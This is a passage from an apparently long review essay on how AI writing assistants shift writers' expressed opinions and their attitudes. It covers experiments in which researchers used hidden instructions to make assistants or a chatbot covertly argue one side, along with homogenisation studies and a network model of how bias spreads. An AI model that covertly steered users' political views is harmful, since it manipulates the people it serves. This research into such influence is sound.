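The writers thus sounded friendlier, while their opinions seemed more extreme. The loss of anger fits the invented example of the tenant whose letter the "Polish" button softened, although these texts were political opinions, not complaints. The changes were smaller when the model worked from the writer's own paragraph. Across 20 scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" a full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one.

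The opinions in this study were more extreme, whereas the essays about money and happiness were neutral, possibly because the models in this study always had some indication of the writer's position and could build a case for it. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on whether money brings happiness may not state a position, and the model may then present both sides. Neither study tested this explanation.

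The word "distortion" in the title also implies that the writer's own paragraph is the accurate one. Participants preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Perhaps some of them had understated their views when writing alone. But most said they would not want an AI to make their political opinions seem more extreme, and a writer can prefer the AI version without realising how a stranger will read it.

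### Nine models and 13 topics

Röttger and colleagues found that opinions came across as more extreme. This effect differs from directional bias, which is a consistent shift of many texts towards the same side. An assistant that made everyone's opinions stronger would help both sides of a debate rather than just one.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested for such a bias in nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. For eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty, the models turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post. For six, including feminism and climate change, they edited an existing Twitter post. Abortion was in both sets, so there were 13 topics in all. The researchers used the system prompt to tell the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning", and asked them to improve the post, make it more engaging or make it more polished.

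The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers. Each classifier measured how similar a text's embedding was to the average embedding of texts that people had labelled as favourable, *s*₊, and to the average for texts they had labelled as opposed, *s*₋. It then calculated

score = exp(*s*₊/τ) / [exp(*s*₊/τ) + exp(*s*₋/τ)]

where τ determines how sharply the score responds to a difference in similarity. The final score was an average of the five, with more weight for the more accurate classifiers. The bias in a rewrite was its score minus the original's.

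For example, using invented numbers, a post with similarities of 0.62 and 0.58 and a τ of 0.05 scores about 0.69. If the model's rewrite has similarities of 0.66 and 0.56, it scores about 0.88, so the model has moved the post 0.19 towards "in favour".

Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's downloadable models, had a statistically significant bias on every topic. When improving posts, it made them more favourable to feminism, legal abortion and action on climate change, and less favourable to atheism. It also made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which doesn't fit a simple left-right leaning. Perhaps models asked for an engaging post tend to turn complaints into enthusiasm, whatever the subject. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though their bias was not significant on a few topics.

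The main analysis left out rewrites that ended up on the opposite side from the original, because few people would knowingly post them. One of these was a climate sceptic's joke:

- **Original post:** "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING. #climatechangehoax"
- **Rewrite by Ministral 3 8B:** "new research shows Arctic ice thinning even in summer", followed by a line about the climate being under pressure and the tag "#ClimateAction"

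The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. The model had missed the sarcasm and added research that the original never mentioned.

Such reversals were common on some topics and rare on others. They also depended heavily on the model. The table shows how often the classifiers placed a rewrite on the opposite side from the original for Gemma 3 12B and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study:

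| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Some of these reversals are probably classifier errors. The classifiers correctly identified the stance of about 87% of the human posts, and the researchers used only originals that the classifiers got right, so any mistake about a rewrite counted as a reversal. Random mistakes would not produce gaps as wide as those for feminism, but a classifier that scored cheerful language as support could. In one example, a voter affectionately asks Clinton's campaign to stop emailing. The rewrite makes the same request more cheerfully, and its score rises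 from 0.718 to 0.984.

Tsirtsis and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they added a political viewpoint to Gemma's system prompt, the biases moved as expected. The shift in favour of abortion shrank and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. So the scores respond to political content, though they may still exaggerate the size of a shift.

The models' stated opinions and the biases in their edits had a correlation of 0.41, as mentioned earlier, so the two could still contradict each other. On atheism, for example, the models expressed favourable opinions, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

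No users took part in this experiment, so it shows what models suggest but not what people would post. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a similar feature for improving posts before withdrawing it in 2026.

### Which changes a writer could notice

If the climate sceptic read the rewrite before posting it, he would surely notice that it had turned his joke into an appeal for action. People also notice when a text stops sounding like them, as the heavy users in the trial did.

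Omissions are harder to spot. The assisted essay on biryani contains no false statements, and a reader can't tell from it that the writer might otherwise have mentioned nutmeg or date chutney. A writer whose draft has been rewritten can compare the two versions, but someone who accepts the suggested word "man" on a keyboard never sees the caption she might have written with "hitter".

A small shift towards the writer's own side may be the hardest to notice, because it looks like better writing. In another of Tsirtsis and colleagues' examples, a feminist remarks wryly that trying to improve the world apparently makes her "ugly". The rewrite describes her as "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rises from 0.704 to 0.965. She may regret losing the irony, but she has no reason to object to the opinion. She also can't tell whether the same assistant strengthens or weakens her opponents'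 posts, since she sees only her own.

Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In a follow-up with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them pop-up warnings such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. They conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people accept these changes. But a general warning doesn't show a writer which sentence overstates her view, and she might respond differently to a display that marked the altered claims and missing details in her own draft.

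## Does writing with an assistant change what people think?

A person can send a text that misstates her view without coming to believe what it says. The tenant whose letter lost its deadline may still think her landlord has behaved badly, and a resident who accepts "invest in more cycle lanes" may still want buses. To detect a change in attitude, researchers have to ask people for their opinion after they finish writing.

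When researchers have had people write with an assistant and then asked for their opinions, the answers have moved towards the side the assistant favoured. But the researchers had deliberately set the assistants to favour a side, and they asked soon after the writing. A much longer experiment with a chatbot found far less movement.

### The 2023 experiment on social media

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran the first large test in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to use an assistant that praised social media, and 491 to use one that criticised it. Bhat and colleagues later analysed the logs from this experiment.

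To make the assistant take a side, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media was good or bad. But when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions shifted to that side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested supported the intended view. An ordinary assistant has no such second instruction, so its suggestions may adapt to a writer's firm views more than they change them.

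A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. People writing alone argued that social media was good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad.

In a survey afterwards, 35% of the participants who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. On the full range of answers, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The assistants had moved the opinions expressed in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much.

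Paid participants might have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Jakesch and colleagues scored the posts from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good). Among people who took less than 160 seconds, each assistant moved the score by 0.38 on average. Among those who took four to six minutes, it still moved the score by 0.20. So haste probably contributed to the effect but can't explain all of it.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions before they wrote, fearing that people who stated an opinion would feel committed to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds. The researchers therefore asked participants afterwards what they had believed before writing. These recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant, so some people may have misremembered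 their earlier views.

Few participants noticed the assistant's leaning. Among those whose assistant contradicted the view they remembered holding, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them. About a third of the people whose assistant agreed with them thought it had inspired or changed their argument, as did a fifth of those whose assistant disagreed.

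### The 2026 experiments on five more topics

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reported two further experiments with 2,582 people. Four of its six authors also worked on the 2023 study, so it is not an independent replication, but it addressed two of that study's main weaknesses.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes both designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. All three groups then answered a survey that disguised the question about standardised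 testing among questions on unrelated topics.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure". The average would shift by the same amount if about half the writers moved one point. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the American constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

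This time the researchers asked participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Those who wrote with an assistant moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not. This is better evidence that people changed their minds than the 2023 study could offer. The range of topics also makes it less likely that the earlier result depended on something specific to social media.

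Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

### Why the warnings may have failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the result surprised the team because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

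Warnings about AI sometimes work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to acquire an AI's bias. In one of its experiments, some participants learned what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others what percentage were right, and a control group learned neither.

The two findings may be compatible. Someone who knows that an AI is wrong 20% of the time can check its next recommendation more carefully, but someone who knows that an assistant opposes the death penalty may still find its point about the constitution convincing, and has no correct answer to check it against. Disclosing that a text came from an AI also seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* compared messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written and not labelled at all,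 on four policies that included geoengineering and college athletes' pay.

Williams-Ceci's team now wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the biased suggestion, while the writer is deciding what to do with it.

### Dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning

Suppose a woman with mixed feelings about fracking accepts a suggested sentence saying that it should be banned. A few minutes later, she says in a survey that she opposes fracking. Williams-Ceci named three possible explanations for a change like this.

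The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. The woman has written something she only half believes. She can't easily take it back, so she changes her opinion to match it.

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory requires no discomfort. It holds that people who lack a firm attitude infer one from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. The woman sees that she has argued for a ban and concludes that she must be against fracking.

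In biased scanning, the assistant changes which considerations come to mind. After several minutes of working with sentences about polluted water, the woman thinks of water before jobs or cheap gas, and she answers the survey with water in mind.

All three predict a shift towards the assistant, but they differ on who should shift most and on what should prevent it:

| Explanation | Who should shift most | What should reduce the shift |
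|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | People who wrote something they disagreed with | An excuse for the text, such as an order to accept every suggestion |
| Self-perception | People with no firm opinion beforehand | Regarding the text as the assistant's work |
| Biased scanning | People who thought longest about one side's reasons | Listing the other side's reasons before answering |

Williams-Ceci acknowledges that the experiments were not designed to choose between these explanations, though they provide some clues. The weaker effect of the list suggests that new information was not the whole cause. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, draws the same conclusion. But people read the list once, before writing, whereas the suggestions appeared as they wrote and continued their own sentences. People may have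 paid more attention to the suggestions.

Jakesch and colleagues also argued against the idea that the assistant persuaded people through information. They reasoned that if its arguments had convinced people, the posts should have drifted gradually towards its side, but they leaned that way from the first sentence. However, the posts show only what people wrote, and someone could accept a critical opening sentence well before changing her mind.

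The researchers also considered whether participants adopted the assistant's view as they would an expert's. Most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable, and even among those it contradicted, only 15% thought it wasn't. However, participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

A better test would randomly assign people either to accept suggestions as usual or to see them without being able to insert them. If both groups' opinions shifted equally, adopting the assistant's words would not be necessary for the shift, which would favour biased scanning. To separate dissonance from self-perception, researchers could also measure opinions beforehand. A larger shift among people who wrote against a firm view would suggest dissonance, while a larger shift among those with no firm view would suggest self-perception.

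### The people who accepted nothing

In the standardised-testing experiment, about 30% of the participants with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions still leaned towards its side. Williams-Ceci concluded that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". If so, writers couldn't avoid the influence just by rejecting the suggestions.

But participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who refused may have held different opinions from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control group averages 3.0 on the five-point scale, while the people who refuse suggestions would have averaged 3.4 even without the assistant, because keen supporters of testing have plenty to say and don't need help. Comparing them with the whole control group would show a difference of 0.4 even if the assistant had changed nobody's mind.

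The comparison could also understate the assistant's influence on the people who accepted none of its suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people whose views conflicted with the assistant's accepted fewer suggestions. If opponents of testing did the same, the people who accepted none would have started out further from the assistant's position. Opinions collected beforehand, like those in the second experiment, would help because researchers could then measure how each person's views changed.

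A writer who refuses every suggestion may still have considered some of them. Bhat and colleagues found that the topics of the suggestions also predicted the words people typed themselves. A person might read the sentence about the constitution, reject it and make the same point in her own words. If her opinion then shifted, self-perception could explain the change as well as biased scanning, because she would still have written the argument.

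### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Researchers paid the participants in these studies to write about a topic and asked for their opinion in the same session. Some may have wanted their survey answer to match the essay they had just submitted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday conditions, but they studied a chatbot, not a writing assistant.

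They built a general AI service with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
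- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instructions.
- **Open persuasion (632 people):** people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The covert chatbot was supposed to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on topics like jobs, taxes or poverty, and only in one or two sentences. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday conversations, so they expected persuasion to be relatively easy.

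| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Its estimate for the $1,500 payment ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7 points.

One reason was that conversations seldom gave the chatbot a suitable occasion to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of them, and after five weeks only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even so, four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

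Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on the people whom the argument did reach. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction influenced opinions only through such conversations, then

effect on people reached = effect of assignment / increase in share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

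This is still about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so rare exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert arguments were also short. Sentences that mentioned basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. More of these brief mentions didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

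### Which result applies to writing

The writing experiments resembled the open conversation more than the covert chatbot, even though the writing assistant's leaning was hidden. The researchers chose the subject, suggestions about it kept appearing, and the survey came soon afterwards. The effects were also similar in size, at nearly half a point on a five-point scale for the writing assistant and 0.49 for the open conversation. Different people answered different questions in the two studies, so the match may be a coincidence.

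Hidden influence isn't always as weak as it was with the covert chatbot. Most people in the writing experiments didn't notice the assistant's leaning, but their opinions still moved. Velez and colleagues found something similar in a pilot study on their own platform. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to defend social media's effects on mental health. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations relative to a group whose chatbot gave a balanced account. This is close to the 0.19 and 0.22 in the 2023 writing experiment, which was also about social media.

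The effect of a biased assistant in daily life should therefore depend heavily on how often people use one to write about disputed subjects. They seem to do so rarely with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues more broadly. Most emails are probably also about everyday matters, such as moving a meeting, where Smart Compose can't do much to change anyone's opinion on an issue like fracking.

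When somebody does write about fracking, however, an inline assistant has an advantage over the covert chatbot because it can make a suggestion about fracking at every pause, without waiting for an opening or changing the subject.

The design of the chatbot experiment could have made the effect larger or smaller than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more opportunities to influence people than it would normally have. But participants knew they might encounter persuasive material, and the instruction was deliberately restrained. Even so, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to keep using it.

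### How long a shift lasts

Neither paper on writing assistants followed people for weeks after the task, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they caused was probably temporary. The best evidence on how long such shifts last comes from the social media pilot. The hidden instructions ran for nine days in July 2026, and Velez and colleagues kept asking the same five questions until the end of September.

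| When people answered | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| While the instructions were active | 0.17 |
| Three weeks later | 0.10 |
| Five to eight weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| About nine weeks later | 0.03 |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear. More than half of the effect remained after three weeks, and most of it was gone after nine. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and the participants talked to a chatbot rather than writing essays.

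There is another hint in the main experiment that such effects fade. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a conversation offering an opening for basic income within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one within a week. These groups were not random, since people who talk about money more often are more likely to have done so recently. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to test whether the effect lasted, but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

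How much fading matters depends on when the opinion is used. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. A writing assistant could do that only if its influence lasted until people voted, or reached them shortly beforehand. But a resident filling in a council survey about cycle lanes gives her opinion as she writes, so the council would count her answer even if the assistant's suggestions changed her mind for only ten minutes.

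Repeated use might renew the effect before it fades, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions. In the basic-income experiment, the weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time, but many participants had encountered the argument only once or not at all. Studying people who write about politics every day with the same assistant would be a better test.

### Assistants that nobody has told to take a side

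Ordinary assistants also have leanings, as IssueBench showed, but those leanings are usually weaker and less consistent than the ones researchers created for these experiments. Röttger and colleagues found that unmodified models changed how readers perceived a writer's opinion, but this doesn't show that the writer's own opinion changed.

An experiment on conversation suggests that a model that hasn't been told to argue for one side may have little effect on people's views. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but models told to argue for one side moved people over ten points further than models without such instructions. The researchers detected no effect from the models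 without these instructions, and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would be meaningful.

This result is evidence against the idea that users will adopt any leaning a model has. It may not carry over to writing, though, because a voter talking with a model treats its opinion as somebody else's, while a writer who accepts a suggestion presents it as her own. That difference could matter a lot if dissonance or self-perception explains the shift. If biased scanning explains it, a mildly slanted assistant should have only a mild effect, because it would make the writer think of reasons on both sides.

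A small effect would also be easy to miss. By the usual standards, an experiment needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations. With 500 people per group, roughly the size of the 2023 study, it could reliably detect a shift of 0.18 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.05 would require more than 6,000 people per group, or somewhat fewer if the researchers measured everyone's opinion beforehand.

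## What happens when many people use the same assistants?

Most of the experiments so far looked at writers one at a time. But an assistant can change a whole collection of texts, even if every writer is pleased with her own. Suppose three tenants write letters that score 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 for bluntness, and landlords respond best to a score of 6. An assistant moves each score 40% of the way towards 6, to 3.6, 5.4 and 7.2. Every letter is now closer to the most effective tone, but the gap between the mildest and the bluntest has shrunk from 6 points to 3.6, and the average has risen from 5 to 5.4.

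The smaller gap is an example of homogenisation, in which texts by different people become more alike, and the higher average is an example of directional bias. The pull towards 6 produced both. Researchers have found homogenisation in experiments, but the evidence that biased edits could move a whole population's opinion comes mainly from a mathematical model.

### Better stories with less variety

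*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people were each asked to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people then each rated six stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

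Stories by people who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people writing alone. Usefulness covered how well a story suited its audience and whether a publisher might develop it. The gains went mostly to less creative writers, whom the researchers identified by asking participants for ten words as different from each other as possible. With five ideas available, the less creative writers' stories were rated about as highly as those of the most creative writers, who gained little from the AI.

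Doshi and Hauser then used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unassisted stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. These percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the range depends on the two most extreme scores.

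Assisted stories were also about four points closer to an AI idea than unassisted stories were. But the researchers compared each assisted story with an idea its own writer had received, and each unassisted story with an idea generated for someone else on the same topic. The difference therefore shows that writers stayed close to the ideas they received, not that those ideas resembled each other.

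Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does better but the group loses something. In the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*, they add that writers who learn that readers prefer their AI-inspired stories have a reason to use AI more, which could reduce variety further. Writers might have to learn this from readers, since those in the experiment rated their own stories no higher when they had access to AI.

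The loss of variety seems to depend on what the assistant contributes. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote metaphors. The collection became less varied when AI supplied the ideas, but it lost little variety when people used AI only to refine and explain their own metaphors.

### Why writers might conform too much

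Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, turn the dilemma into a mathematical model. Each writer chooses how far to move from her own style towards the assistant's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). She weighs the reward for clear, familiar prose (*b*), the cost of not sounding like herself (*c*) and the value of standing out from other writers (*θ*). If all writers have the same preferences and *b* is more than twice *θ*, then

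each writer's own choice = (*b* − *θ*) / (*b* − *θ* + *c*)

best choice for the group = (*b* − 2*θ*) / (*b* − 2*θ* + *c*)

With invented values of *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *θ* = 1, each writer moves two-thirds of the way towards the assistant's style, although the group would be better off if everyone moved halfway. Writers move too far because each one who adopts the common style also makes other people's writing less distinctive, and she has no reason to take that loss into account.

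If nobody values standing out (*θ* = 0), the two formulas give the same answer, and the convergence is simply useful standardisation. The model can't show how much real writers value standing out, because Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit it to data on people.

### Style and meaning in 880,000 texts

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues published a much larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, academic papers and political speeches. They also had three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rewrite thousands of human-written texts. According to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

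The researchers' complexity score combined measures such as the variety of a text's vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. The percentages refer to variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation fell by about 11% to 29%.

Not every model had this effect on every kind of text. GPT-3.5 left the variance of a set of personal essays almost unchanged. When Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of academic papers, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, although the increase was not statistically significant. All three models are much older than those in current assistants.

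The rewrites largely kept the original content. In 87% of cases, the similarity score between the two versions was above 0.95 out of 1. Four people checked 20 of the rewrites and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. A high score shows that two texts contain mostly the same information, but a rewrite could score high and still reverse a single reason, like the reversal Abdulhai and colleagues found in a student's essay.

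Rewriting also removed some clues about the writers. Programs that guess traits such as age or personality from a text were on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten versions. For example, the link between pronouns and extraversion weakened, though the link between negative words and neuroticism remained. Psychologists who study people through their language would lose information, but a job applicant might prefer to reveal less.

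*emb-diversity* (2026) found a similar contrast between style and meaning in about 800 essays by people and 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between two essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. The average distance in style was 0.348 for people and only 0.089 for models. The models wrote their essays themselves, so the figures show what a fully automated collection might look like, not what people write with some help from a model.

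Texts can resemble one another even when each has a varied vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that AI-generated documents had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, by about two standard deviations. A reader may therefore find a single AI-generated text more varied than usual, and notice the sameness only after reading many.

Sourati and colleagues also looked for changes outside the laboratory and found that writing complexity became less varied after ChatGPT's release in all three datasets they followed over time. They then used a Granger test, which checks whether adding past AI use to past variance improves predictions of later variance. For Reddit stories, the only significant result came at a delay of 14 periods, and the researchers acknowledge that trying many delays makes false positives more likely. The rewriting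 experiment is better evidence of cause, because the texts were the same before the models changed them.

### AI text on the web

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, estimated how common AI text has become. They took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. They then used a detection program by the company Pangram to score each page for signs that AI had written or substantially edited it.

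The program found such signs on 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. In the first half of 2026, it flagged about 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

Some habits of AI writing have also become more common. The table compares the first halves of 2023 and 2026, for pages published after ChatGPT's release:

| Feature | Uses per 10,000 words, 2023 | Uses per 10,000 words, 2026 |
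|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words typical of AI, such as "delve" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

These trends show that AI text is spreading, but not how much of the change comes from writing assistants. A company that generates thousands of product pages and a shopkeeper who uses an assistant to polish her own description can both add to the total. Assistance may also be harder to detect than automated writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found no consistent signature in text that AI had only edited.

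The sample also probably underrepresents pages that require a login or payment, according to Pew Research Center's account of its methods, and it includes no private email. Only 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date, and they were not a random selection, so the 35% figure may not hold for all new pages. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake. Such errors have little effect on the overall trend, but they would matter to someone whose page the detector wrongly flagged.

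The frequency of particular words is an even less direct measure. The use of AI-typical words nearly doubled during 2023 and then changed little, while the share of AI pages kept growing. People may pick up such words from what they read, or avoid them. In a master's thesis, *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) investigates how language might change if writers avoid expressions that readers now associate with machines.

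More AI text does not necessarily mean less variety. Jonas Dolezal and colleagues, whose separate estimate that 35% of new websites contain AI text matches Pew's, also examined variety. According to Astrobobo's *AI text now comprises 35% of new web content* (2026), they found that AI text was associated with less variety in meaning, but found only mixed support for wider fears about lost diversity and uniform style. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting preserved meaning, but their models started from finished texts, while many web pages may start from an AI's ideas. The metaphor experiment suggests that this difference matters.

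### How a bias could spread through a network

Homogenisation makes texts less varied, and a directional bias in those texts might also change what readers believe. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured the bias in single rewrites, modelled this possible effect. Their model extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard account of social influence that sociologists have tested in experiments with people.

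Opinions on a topic run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the model works like this:

1. Each person starts with an innate opinion, *x*(0).
2. Everyone writes a post, and an assistant edits it. A post that expressed the opinion *x* now expresses f(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*. Here *ν* is the opinion that the assistant treats as neutral, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps.
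3. Each person reads the edited posts of her neighbours, the people who influence her, and takes a weighted average of the opinions in them.
4. She forms a new opinion from her innate one, with weight *λ*, and the average of her neighbours' posts, with weight 1 − *λ*. The number *λ* is her stubbornness.
5. Everyone writes again, starting from their new opinions.

In symbols, if *W*ᵢⱼ is the influence of person *j* on person *i*, then

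*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ* *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*) × Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ f(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

The assistant acts like an "invisible neighbor" of everyone in the network, one who always holds the opinion *ν*.

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the final change in average opinion with the one-off bias, the average change from editing everyone's first post. If the average innate opinion is *x̄*, the one-off bias is (1 − *m*)(*ν* − *x̄*). The final change equals this bias multiplied by

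(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

The formula holds if everyone uses the assistant, everyone is equally stubborn, and each person exerts as much influence in total as she receives. The last condition holds in a network where friends influence each other equally. The network amplifies the bias (the factor is greater than 1) only if *m*(1 − *λ*) > *λ*.

Suppose *λ* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8, *ν* = 0.8 and the average opinion starts at 0.40. Editing moves the average post to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the one-off bias is 0.08. The factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.59. The average opinion therefore ends about 0.13 higher, at about 0.53, which means a population that leaned against the proposal now leans slightly in favour.

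This happens gradually. After one round, the average opinion is 0.456, a smaller change than the one-off bias, because people still give some weight to their innate opinions. They then write new posts from their changed opinions, the assistant edits those too, and the average rises to 0.487, then 0.505, before levelling off. The posts end at an average of 0.58, so anyone judging public opinion from them would think it had moved further than it had.

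Stubbornness makes a large difference. With the other numbers unchanged, the results are:

| Stubbornness *λ* | Amplification factor | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

In a population with a stubbornness of 0.5 or more, the network weakens the assistant's bias instead of amplifying it, whatever the value of *m*.

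### The simulations

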